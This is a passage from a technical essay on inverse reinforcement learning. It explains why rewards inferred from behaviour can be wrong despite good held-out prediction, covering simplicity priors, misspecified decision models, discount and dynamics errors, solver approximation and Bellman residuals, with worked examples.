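2. A short program turns the policy into each degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the instruction is to return this policy whatever the reward.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the lowest complexity that any compatible pair can have.
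4. Reversing both the reward and the decision model also takes a short program, so the opposite pair is about as complex as the sensible one.
5. The sensible pair is considerably more complex than the minimum.

The compatibility of all these pairs is an unconditional theorem. Steps 1 to 4 are theorems only if the chosen programming language makes the basic operations short, such as applying $p$ to $R$ or negating both, which is why Armstrong and Mindermann call their results semi-formal. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, these operations take a line or two in ordinary programming languages, so the condition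 is easy to accept.

Step 5 is a conjecture, supported by three arguments. First, a sensible account of a person has to include the size of every bias, and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Second, judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so they seem to contain information that the policy does not. Third, people have thought about rationality for a very long time without finding a simple recipe for separating wishes from mistakes.

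If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the true one. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program, a sensible pair that needs ten more bits than a degenerate pair has odds of about a thousand to one against it. If the conjecture is wrong, the sensible pair ties with the degenerate pairs. It ties with the opposite pair in either case.

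Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours a reward of zero, and penalising only complicated decision models favours the greedy one. Some people have suggested requiring the reward and the decision model to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

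### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person went wrong. Since the impossibility result applies to human observers as well as algorithms, this agreement must depend on shared assumptions that people did not get from watching behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a small set of these assumptions and infer the rest from data.

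This seems to me the right way to read the theorem, which covers every conceivable decision model, including many that are psychologically implausible. It shows that some restriction on the model has to come from outside the behaviour, but not that any particular restriction is wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) similarly concludes that a method must either assume the decision model or learn it from data. Learning it in a supervised way also requires outside information, because the training examples must pair behaviour with a reward that is already known.

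Held-out data cannot test a normative assumption, just as they cannot test an anchor payoff, because the compatible pairs that the assumption excludes predict behaviour as well as the pairs it keeps.

### Decision models that are only slightly wrong

In practice, analysts assume a reasonable model of how people decide, such as the soft model, and hope that it is close enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the fit still gives a definite reward, the one that the assumed model implies, but that this need not be the demonstrator's own reward.

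Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the two agree. Suppose the analyst assumes a decision model $f$ and the demonstrator really follows $g$. With unlimited data, the analyst finds a reward $\hat r$ that satisfies

$$f(\hat r) = g(r)$$

where $r$ is the true reward. This condition means that the fitted model predicts the demonstrator perfectly, so the results bear directly on what a perfect held-out score is worth. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$ if every such $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r$. They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

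| Assumed decision model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Noisy choice now, with values computed as if all later choices were optimal | Any, provided the demonstrator's most probable actions are the best ones | A wrong noise scale |
| Soft model | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise scale |

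The middle row shows that if the analyst only needs the best policy, the demonstrator's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as every action has a nonzero probability and the best action is the most common one in every situation. For example, a driver could go the right way 60% of the time at easy junctions and 95% at hard ones, and the analyst could still identify the best policy. The condition fails if the driver usually goes the wrong way at any junction, which is the kind of mistake that systematic biases produce.

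Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the all-or-nothing standard with a distance between rewards, which is 0 when they rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. For both kinds of noisy model, they prove that the inferred reward stays within a given distance of the true one exactly when the demonstrator behaves as the assumed model would for some reward within that distance of the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a condition of this kind. If a reward near the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers to new dynamics about as well as the demonstrator's own. But checking the condition requires the true reward. Even when the fit is perfect,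 the analyst knows only that some reward explains the behaviour under the assumed model and cannot tell how far that reward is from the true one.

### An error in the discount factor or the dynamics

Discount factors are hard to measure, and analysts often choose one somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate (2023) show that almost no decision model is robust to any error in the discount factor. They prove that if a decision model gives the same policy before and after shaping, fitting it with the wrong discount factor can produce a reward whose best policies are wrong, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. They prove the same for errors in the dynamics when the decision model gives the same policy before and after S′-redistribution, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while preserving their average.

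These conditions cover nearly every model in use. Shaping should not affect any model with exponential discounting, and redistribution should not affect any model that uses expected values. Skalse and Abate add in their longer treatment that every policy computed from the optimal long-run values is vulnerable to an error in the dynamics.

The 2024 paper shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, a question the 2023 paper left open. The distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more, however small the error in the discount factor or the dynamics.

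The two-room example shows where such a large error comes from. The demonstrator there has a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the analyst fits with $\hat\gamma = 0.89$. As before, the analyst can choose any function $v$ for the values of the states and get a reward that predicts perfectly. Comparing that reward with the true one gives

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \text{shaping} + (\gamma - \hat\gamma)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

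The shaping is harmless here, but the last term is a real error. It adds to the reward a hundredth of $v$ for each state the demonstrator reaches. How much this matters depends on $v$. An analyst who correctly assumes that staying in A and leaving B both have reward 0 gets values of about 8.4 for A and 10.0 for B, and infers rewards of −0.98 for moving to B and 1.02 for staying there. These are very close to the true rewards of −1 and 1.

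But setting $v$ to 0 for A and −300 for B fits the behaviour equally well. The last term then subtracts 3 from every step that ends in B, which outweighs the true reward of 1 for staying there. A planner that uses this reward with the correct discount factor will leave B and remain in A, giving up the 10 that staying in B is worth. If the discount error were only 0.001, setting $v$ to −3,000 for B would have the same effect.

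However, a planner that also used the mistaken discount factor of 0.89 would choose correctly in this example, because the reward was inferred using that factor. Errors arise when someone reuses the reward with a different discount factor, for instance to plan on behalf of a demonstrator whom they consider short-sighted. The harmful reward also contains values in the hundreds, including −302.5 for leaving B, so a modest limit on the size of rewards would exclude it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards can remove the bad cases, although the true reward then has to satisfy the restriction.

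For the dynamics, they describe a grid on which a step to the right is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either diagonal. One reward gives 1 for all three outcomes. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the rewards for the other directions follow the same pattern, a demonstrator who thinks the floor is slippery behaves identically under both. If the floor is actually firm, the diagonal outcomes never happen, and the first reward favours going right while the second favours going left.

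Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous decision model guarantees an accurate inferred reward if the policy changes, however small the change. The simplest example is a demonstrator who is nearly indifferent between two actions. With a noise scale of 1, a preference of 0.02 for one action makes the demonstrator choose it 50.5% of the time, and the opposite preference makes it 49.5%. Mistaking one policy for the other adds only about 0.0002 to the expected log loss, but the inferred reward then ranks the two actions in the wrong order. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because shaping can account for most of that size while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

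### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, which they fit by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the decision model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's policy to the assumed one, with both policies based on the same reward.

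Their first theorem concerns continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset, any assumed model and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a demonstrator whose policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the assumed model in every state and for every reward, and whose most probable actions are the recorded ones. For this demonstrator, the squared error in $\theta$ is still more than half its largest possible value. If the parameters are unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large.

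The proof gives the demonstrator a bias towards tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In one example, the demonstrator picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers when $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers when $\theta$ is near 1. This demonstrator's $\theta$ is near 0, but they are also irrationally biased towards a tiny interval next to 1. The only recorded choice falls in that interval, so the analyst wrongly concludes that $\theta$ is near 1.

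Hong and colleagues stress that this bias is adversarial, since it depends on which actions happened to be in the data. A held-out test would probably expose it, because fresh choices from the same demonstrator would rarely land in the sliver, and predicting them with $\theta$ near 1 would raise log loss by about 0.16 per choice. The theorem shows how inference from a particular dataset can go wrong, whereas the errors Skalse and Abate describe persist with unlimited data and perfect prediction.

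The second theorem gives a guarantee. Write $\theta^*$ for the true parameters, $\hat\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big) \right]$$

So the squared reward error is at most proportional to the error in the decision model, and a more accurate model gives a tighter bound. The theorem assumes that the true parameters are the only ones that fit best under the correct decision model. It also assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in $\theta$, meaning it curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$.

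With unlimited data, the result follows from the earlier split of the log loss into entropy and divergence. At the true $\theta^*$, the assumed model's log loss is the entropy plus the model error. The log loss at the fitted $\hat\theta$ is at least the entropy, so moving from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta^*$ raises the loss by at most the model error. By strong concavity, the same move raises the loss by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance between them, so the squared distance is at most $2/c$ times the model error.

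This derivation also shows why a good held-out score does not strengthen the guarantee. The bound depends on the assumed model's prediction error *with the true reward*. A held-out test measures the model's error with the fitted reward, and that error can be zero even when the error with the true reward is large.

Hong and colleagues also prove that the model error is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, and likewise for the dynamics. This does not contradict Skalse and Abate, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Most importantly, Hong and colleagues assume strong concavity. Shaping does not change the log-probability, so in that direction $c$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The ruinous reward in the two-room example came from a large move in such a direction. Hong and colleagues deliberately treat this ambiguity as a separate problem from a wrong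 decision model. Skalse and Abate show that the two problems interact, because even a small error in the discount factor turns harmless shaping into harmful shaping.

The other differences matter less. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between parameters, which can be small for two weak rewards with opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate require robustness for every reward in the allowed set, so one bad pair counts as failure even if most rewards would be fine.

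Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward and strong concavity. Skalse and Abate fairly object that the first is rare in practice and the second is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues themselves give a small grid example that violates concavity, because going up is the best choice when $\theta$ is low or high but not in between. Their assumptions are much more plausible, though, when the reward has a few parameters that each visibly change behaviour, like the 22 weights in the taxi model, than when it has a separate number for every action in every state. They also report encouraging experiments with simulated biases and human players.

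Even then, the guarantee can be too loose to use. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the formula allows a model error of up to 3.6. Even a model that gives each action a probability of 50% never has an error above 0.69. The actual model error in the two-room example is below 0.0001.

### How little the score may move

With real data, no combination of reward and decision model fits perfectly, and the analyst chooses the one that predicts best. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the best predictor can have the wrong reward. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull tasks predicts 99% of days correctly. A model with the right goal and a perfect account of the person's plan for reaching it predicts every day correctly. But if that account is slightly wrong, so that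 the model predicts a day off on two of the 99 working days, its accuracy falls to 98% and the analyst chooses the model in which the person enjoys dull tasks.

Log loss does not remove the problem. If the "enjoys dull tasks" model gives the dull task a probability of 99% every day, its average log loss over the 100 days is 0.056, including the large penalty for day 100. A model with the right goal that gives the correct action 94% each day has a worse log loss, 0.062. A random hold-out can make the problem worse, because a test set of 20 days has an 80% chance of leaving out day 100.

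In a second example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working has a utility of −1 for her, and finishing brings a reward of unknown size that shrinks very slightly with each day's delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice, like many people who care about their work, leaves it to the last day.

Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two decision models. One assumed that she was optimal apart from random noise. The other allowed that she might be a hyperbolic discounter, who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate and so keeps putting off unpleasant work. After she had waited six days, inference with the first model gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. Inference with the second never did. The first model's conclusion was wrong,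 but it correctly predicted, eight days in a row, that she would wait. When she finally did the work, inference with the first model attributed the whole sequence to noise. The estimate of the reward returned to roughly where it had started, so under that model her choices had provided almost no information about how much she cared.

Steinhardt and Evans note, against their own argument, that real data contain far more detail than "worked" or "didn't work". Someone studying for an exam will choose particular chapters, practise old questions and stop when the exam is over, and a model with the right goal should predict these details better than one in which the person just likes studying. They call this objection reasonable but reply that similar expectations have failed before. Sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory, yet language models that treated text as a simple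 chain of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees, because the trees only mattered in unusual cases.

That comparison comes from an earlier generation of language models, and one example cannot show how often the same thing would happen with rewards. The objection is right about a perfect model, since no model can have a lower expected log loss than the true one. The reply concerns models that have the right goal but are slightly wrong about everything else, which are the only kind anyone is likely to build for people. Such a model predicts better than one with the wrong goal only if the details that reveal the goal are common enough to outweigh its other mistakes.

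Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. This would help in their example, but the analyst already needs some idea of what the person is trying to achieve to identify those predictions.

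## Why approximation error and a wrong decision model look alike

The theorems on wrong decision models assume that the analyst can compute exactly what a model implies for a given reward. This is rarely possible in large environments, so analysts use approximate solvers. Fitting then adjusts the reward until the solver's output matches the recorded behaviour, so errors in the reward can offset the solver's errors and hide them. People also take shortcuts when they plan. If a solver that plans only a few steps ahead predicts a demonstrator well, the demonstrator may really plan that way, or errors in the inferred reward may be compensating for the later steps the solver ignores.

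### Why large problems need shortcuts

Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood usually means solving the soft Bellman equation again for every trial reward. Rawat and Rust explain that one pass over $S$ states and $A$ actions takes on the order of $AS^2$ arithmetic operations, since any action might lead to any state. At a discount factor of 0.99, cutting the initial error by a factor of 1,000 can take 688 passes. Policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of a policy and improving it, needs only a few rounds, but each round takes on the order of $S^3$ operations.

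The number of states also grows quickly with the number of continuous quantities that describe the state. If the analyst divides each of $d$ quantities into $N$ levels, there are $N^d$ states. Ten levels for each of six quantities, such as a drone's position and velocity in three dimensions, give a million states. One round of policy iteration then takes around $10^{18}$ operations. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. With three continuous state variables and one continuous choice, halving the permitted error multiplies Chow and Tsitsiklis's lower bound on computation by 128.

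A problem's structure can greatly reduce the computation needed. In a road network, each segment leads to only a few others, so the calculation can skip most of the $S^2$ possible transitions. Even so, training the global model in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* took 1.4 GPU-years.

One common shortcut is to limit how far ahead the solver plans. MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, vary the planning horizon to move between copying actions, which takes little computation, and inferring a reward with full planning, which generalises better to new states. They found that a short horizon greatly reduced the computation needed for planning and still generalised better than copying. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, match short stretches of behaviour and combine the results, which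 lets them handle noisy systems with many continuous variables. Methods also differ in how they treat rewards beyond the horizon. MacGlashan and Littman's method counts them as zero, whereas the Google Maps solver counts those along the single best route from the horizon to the destination.

Another shortcut is function approximation, which replaces the table of values with a formula that has far fewer adjustable numbers, such as a neural network. Rawat and Rust describe a method by Luo and Sang that fits the reward parameters $\theta$ and the value parameters $\phi$ together, by maximising

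$$\log L - \lambda\,\mathrm{BE}(\phi,\theta)$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data and BE is the mean squared amount by which the approximate values violate the Bellman equation. With a finite $\lambda$, the fit can accept a larger violation in exchange for better predictions. The values then explain the behaviour well, but they are no longer quite the values that the reward implies.

Solvers can also average over a few sampled outcomes rather than all of them. If a ferry is cancelled one day in a hundred and the solver draws 20 outcomes, there is an 82% chance that none of them is a cancellation. If drivers avoid the ferry because of that risk and the solver misses it, the inferred reward has to account for their choice some other way, for instance with a penalty for taking ferries.

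Some of these shortcuts are themselves decision models, so the two are hard to separate. In the Google Maps solver, an unlimited horizon gives the soft model, a horizon of one step gives the model with noisy choice now and optimal choices later, and a horizon of zero gives perfect optimality. An engineer who shortens the horizon to save time therefore also changes the assumption about how drivers decide. This is why the ten-step horizon, which predicted best, could be taken as a hypothesis about people.

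### Four parts of the error

To measure how much each problem contributes, the analyst first has to choose one reward from each set of rewards that predict the same behaviour. Otherwise, two rewards could differ by a large shaping term that has no effect on the predicted behaviour. The analyst can use known payoffs to make this choice, such as the payoff of an anchor action in each state, but if those payoffs are wrong, they add an error that the formula below leaves out.

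Write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the one the program returns. Three other rewards lie between them:

- $r_{\text{model}}$ is the best fit with the assumed decision model, an exact solver and unlimited data.
- $r_{\text{solver}}$ is the best fit with the approximate solver and unlimited data.
- $r_n$ is the best fit with the approximate solver and the $n$ observations actually available.

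Adding and subtracting these gives

$$\hat r - r = \underbrace{(\hat r - r_n)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{(r_n - r_{\text{solver}})}_{\text{statistical}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{solver}} - r_{\text{model}})}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(r_{\text{model}} - r)}_{\text{misspecification}}$$

Optimisation error arises when the search for the best reward stops early or gets stuck. Statistical error comes from having limited data. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any method. But each part can be positive or negative, so a small total does not mean the parts are small.

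For example, suppose a walker can go home for a reward of 1 or take a trail of three segments, each worth the same unknown amount $w$, with no turning back. There is no discounting. The walker takes the trail 88% of the time, which is odds of about $\exp(2)$, so with a noise scale of 1 the trail must seem worth 2 more than going home. If the walker adds up all three segments, then $3w - 1 = 2$ and $w = 1$, but if the walker only thinks two segments ahead, then $2w - 1 = 2$ and $w = 1.5$.

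| Walker | True reward per segment | Inferred with exact planning | Inferred with two-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans the whole trail | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Plans two segments ahead | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every fit in the table scores 88% on held-out data. Suppose an analyst assumes exact planning but uses a two-step solver to save time. For the short-sighted walker, the misspecification error of −0.5 and the approximation error of +0.5 cancel, so the inferred reward is right. For the walker who plans the whole trail, there is only the approximation error, so the inferred reward is wrong by 0.5. The held-out score is the same for both because it depends only on the final policy. If the analyst had instead declared two-step planning as the decision model, the same program would have had no approximation error for either walker, and the 0.5 error for the second walker would have counted as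 misspecification.

The mistake matters when someone reuses the inferred reward. Suppose the walker plans the whole trail, and a new planner that also counts all three segments uses the inferred value of 1.5 per segment. The planner will value the trail at 4.5, although it is worth 3. If the alternative is worth 4, the planner will choose the trail and get 1 less than it could have.

Statistical error can make the inferred reward more accurate while making the predictions worse. If, by chance, this walker takes the trail on only 82 of 100 recorded occasions, the two-step solver infers about 1.26 per segment, which is closer to the truth than 1.5. But the expected held-out log loss rises by 0.014, because the walker usually takes the trail more than 82% of the time.

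### The prize and the waypoint

In the trail example, the solver's error changed the size of the inferred reward. Such an error can also put the reward in the wrong place. In another example, a demonstrator either quits for a reward of 1 or starts a path of three forced steps. The second step ends at a waypoint and the third at a prize. The noise scale is again 1, there is no discounting, and the demonstrator starts the path 88% of the time.

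If the demonstrator plans exactly, the whole path must be worth 3. The demonstrator's behaviour cannot show where on the path that reward comes from, because the demonstrator makes no choices after starting. An analyst who assumes there is no reward before the prize will infer that the prize is worth 3.

A solver that adds up only the next two rewards leaves out the prize. If the analyst allows a reward only on the prize, this solver predicts that the demonstrator will start 27% of the time, however large the prize is, and a held-out test will reveal the error. If the analyst also allows a reward on the waypoint, the fit assigns it a reward of 3 and predicts 88%. A short-sighted demonstrator who actually likes the waypoint would produce the same data.

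Now suppose someone blocks the path just beyond the waypoint, and the demonstrator knows it.

| Planning | Where the 3 is | Predicted starts, path open | Predicted starts, path blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Prize | 88% | 27% |
| Two steps | Waypoint | 88% | 88% |
| Exact | Waypoint | 88% | 88% |
| Two steps | Prize | 27% | 27% |

If the demonstrator wants the prize, the blocked path leads to nothing and quitting is better by 1, but the block makes no difference to a demonstrator who wants the waypoint. The analyst who used the two-step solver would badly mispredict what a demonstrator who wants the prize does here, despite a perfect held-out score.

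Moving the 3 from the prize to the waypoint is shaping, with a potential of 3 at the waypoint and 0 everywhere else. Exact planning produces the same behaviour under both rewards, because the 3 added on reaching the waypoint is subtracted on the next step. The two-step calculation stops before that subtraction, so it seems to show which reward is right even though the behaviour fits both. It favours the waypoint only because the prize is beyond the two steps it covers.

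### When the wrong horizon predicts better

*On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) tested whether an analyst can find the right horizon by trying several and keeping the one with the best held-out score. The tests used simulations where the answer was known. The demonstrators planned perfectly with a discount factor of 0.99, on grids where they either sought a few goals or responded to nearby objects.

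For each of 20 discount factors below the true value of 0.99, the researchers fitted a reward to 80% of the recorded choices and counted mistakes in predicting the other 20%. They kept the discount factor with the fewest mistakes, and repeated this in ten random environments for each of four tasks. In every task, and with both inference methods they tried, the selected discount factor led to policies that matched the demonstrator in more states than policies fitted with the true value. An analyst who took the selected discount factor to be the demonstrator's own would have wrongly concluded that the demonstrator was short-sighted.

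The explanation is overfitting. When distant rewards count for more, a larger set of policies can be optimal for some reward, so a limited dataset constrains the fit less. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the value lost by the fitted policy:

$$\text{loss} \;\leq\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{S\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

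Here $\gamma_0$ is the true discount factor, $\hat\gamma$ the one used in fitting, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $N$ the number of recorded choices and $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ the number of policies that can be optimal. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the error from limited data, which grows as $\hat\gamma$ rises. The second is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, which shrinks to zero as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. The sum is smallest at an intermediate value of $\hat\gamma$.

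The bound is too loose to locate that point. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone is $90R_{\max}$, while the largest possible loss is $100R_{\max}$. The experiments are better evidence, but they measured agreement with the demonstrator's actions under unchanged dynamics, not the accuracy of the reward. They therefore don't rule out the danger, described in the previous section, of reusing such a reward with the true discount factor.

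Xu and colleagues recommend learning the reward and the horizon together. This is sensible for predicting actions, but it means that the same behaviour can be explained by adjusting either the reward or the horizon. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider several demonstrators who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. They find that not knowing the discount factors enlarges the set of rewards that fit the behaviour.

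### Checking the solver

The easiest check is to keep the inferred reward and plan further ahead with it. In the trail example, keeping the inferred 1.5 per segment but counting all three segments raises the predicted share of walks from 88% to 97%, so the analyst learns that the inferred reward depended on the solver.

In the waypoint example, the same check shows no error. The inferred prize is worth 0, so counting it leaves the prediction at 88%. With the fitted reward, the shortcut gives the same result as solving the problem exactly.

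Refitting the reward with the better solver is a stronger test, but its result depends on how the method chooses among equally good fits. A search that starts from the waypoint reward is already at one of the best fits and can stay there. With a tiny penalty on squared rewards, the refit would instead assign 1.5 to the waypoint and 1.5 to the prize, and the predicted rate of starting the blocked path would fall from 88% to 62%. An analyst who sees a change this large can tell that the data do not determine the answer, but has no more reason to believe 62% than 88% or 27%.

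Comparing different algorithms can catch programming mistakes and searches that got stuck. Rawat and Rust warn that neural-network approximations can have many local optima, so a small change in the reward parameters can make the computed values jump. Starting the search from several points helps reveal this. Agreement between algorithms is less informative when they solve the same equations. Aguirregabiria and Mira showed that their faster method of fitting economic models, if it converges, gives the same estimate as the slower method that solves the full problem for every trial reward. The two methods would therefore agree even if the demonstrator did not plan as the model assumes.

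The analyst can also solve small instances exactly, such as a single town instead of a country. The Google Maps researchers found that a direct solution method for part of their calculation was faster than their usual one on artificial street grids of up to about 10,000 nodes, so exact comparisons are practical at that scale. But a small instance may leave out whatever causes the approximation error. For example, a two-step solver makes no error on a two-step path, so testing it there would not reveal its errors on longer paths.

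Even a complete set of checks only shows what the assumed decision model implies. On the trail, the checks would show that exact planning gives 1 per segment and two-step planning gives 1.5, but which figure is correct depends on how the walker plans. For the short-sighted walker, replacing the two-step solver with an exact one makes the inferred reward less accurate, even though the computation is more accurate.

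People do not plan perfectly. Rawat and Rust note that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, beats every human player. They add that researchers have done relatively little to infer the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or to determine whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from mistaken beliefs. By comparing exact and approximate planning in simulations, a researcher can separate the solver's error from the decision model's, but only because the researcher has specified both the reward and the planner.

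### Bellman residuals

When the problem is too large to solve exactly, the analyst can still measure how far the computed values are from satisfying the Bellman equation. Let $T$ be the operation that applies the right-hand side of the equation to a set of values. The exact values $V$ satisfy $V = TV$. For approximate values $\tilde V$, the Bellman residual is the largest difference between $\tilde V$ and $T\tilde V$ in any state.

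A small residual limits the error in the values. The error $V - \tilde V$ equals $(TV - T\tilde V) + (T\tilde V - \tilde V)$. The first part is at most $\gamma$ times the original error, because each application of $T$ shrinks differences by at least that factor, and the second is at most the residual. Rearranging gives

$$\max_s |V(s) - \tilde V(s)| \;\leq\; \frac{\text{residual}}{1-\gamma}$$

Rawat and Rust state this for ordinary optimal choice. Kang proves that the soft Bellman equation shrinks differences in the same way, so the bound holds for the softmax model too.

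The guarantee is weak when $\gamma$ is close to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 100 to every correct value leaves a residual of only 1, because applying $T$ reduces the excess from 100 to 99. Rawat and Rust note that a constant shift like this doesn't change which actions are chosen.

The same residual can also occur when the computed values are seriously wrong. Suppose a junction leads to two districts, and nobody who enters one ever leaves it. If the computed values are 100 too high throughout the eastern district and correct in the western one, the residual is still 1, but at the junction going east looks 99 better than it should. When fitting the reward, the search would have to offset this error with a false penalty of 99 for going east.

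Rawat and Rust cite a method by Nguyen that addresses part of this problem by subtracting the residual at a reference state from the residual at every other state. With a reference state in the western district, the adjusted residual is 0 for the harmless shift and 1 for the error in the eastern district. This separates the two cases, although an analyst might still consider a residual of 1 negligible.

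An approximation error can also look small or large depending on the scale used to measure it. When the Google Maps researchers tried Arnoldi iteration, a standard numerical routine, its error looked reasonable on the ordinary scale but became very large on a logarithmic one. The routine worked with exponentials of the values, which become tiny far from the destination. A few states near the destination therefore dominated the ordinary error, while the turn probabilities everywhere else depended on ratios between tiny numbers, which even a small error can distort.

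When residuals are estimated from recorded transitions and the analyst sees only one next state for each recorded action, the squared error also includes the randomness of that outcome. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. Even with correct values, the average squared error is 20.25. Minimising this error would favour values that make the two outcomes look more alike than they are. Some methods estimate this extra variance separately and subtract it.

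Even a residual of zero does not show that the reward is right. In the waypoint example, the two-step solver's values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly for a wrong reward, with 3 on the waypoint and 0 on the prize.

### Bounding the errors within an assumed model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives one of the clearest accounts of how computational and statistical errors reach the reward. Its method, GenPQR, first estimates the demonstrator's policy, which any classifier that outputs probabilities can do. It then fixes one reward from each equivalent set by requiring

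$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s)$$

where the analyst chooses the weights $\mu$ and the known average reward $g$. An anchor action is the special case in which $\mu$ puts all the weight on one action. With the noise scale set to 1, the method next solves

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')$$

and recovers the reward by subtracting the $\mu$-weighted average of $Q$ in each state and adding $g(s)$.

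There are therefore two places for estimation to go wrong, and the paper's bound treats them separately:

$$\|\hat r - r_{\text{model}}\| \;\leq\; \sqrt{C_\mu}\left\{\|\hat Q - Q_{\hat\pi}\| + \left(1 + \frac{\gamma\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\right)\|\log\hat\pi - \log\pi\|\right\}$$

The double bars mean the root-mean-square error over the demonstrator's own states and actions. $Q_{\hat\pi}$ is the exact solution for the estimated policy, so the first term in the braces measures error in solving the equation and the second measures error in estimating the policy. The constant $C_\mu$ is the largest ratio between the weight $\mu$ gives an action and the probability that the demonstrator takes it. If the demonstrator takes the anchor action only 1% of the time in some state, $C_\mu$ is at least 100 and the bound is at least ten times the quantity in braces. $C$ measures how well the recorded data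 cover the situations that arise when someone acts according to $\mu$.

The policy term uses errors in log-probabilities, which can be large even when they barely affect prediction. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action once in 1,000 choices and the classifier estimates the rate as once in 10,000. This error adds 0.0014 to the expected log loss for that choice. But in a one-off choice between two actions, it makes the inferred reward of the rare action 2.3 too low relative to the other.

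When GenPQR solves for $Q$ by repeated regression, a more detailed bound splits the first term into three parts. The optimisation error falls in proportion to $\gamma^K$ after $K$ rounds, the statistical error comes from having limited data for each regression, and the approximation error remains when the chosen family of functions cannot represent the solution.

The paper's simulations show how much the second stage can affect the reward error. GenPQR and an earlier method, DeepPQR, use the same policy estimate, so the policy's held-out score is the same for both. With 200 recorded trajectories in which the demonstrator took the anchor action about 16% of the time, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor action, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60, respectively. In a separate test with 40 possible actions,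 DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. DeepPQR estimates its values only from cases where the demonstrator took the anchor action, and these become rarer as the number of actions grows.

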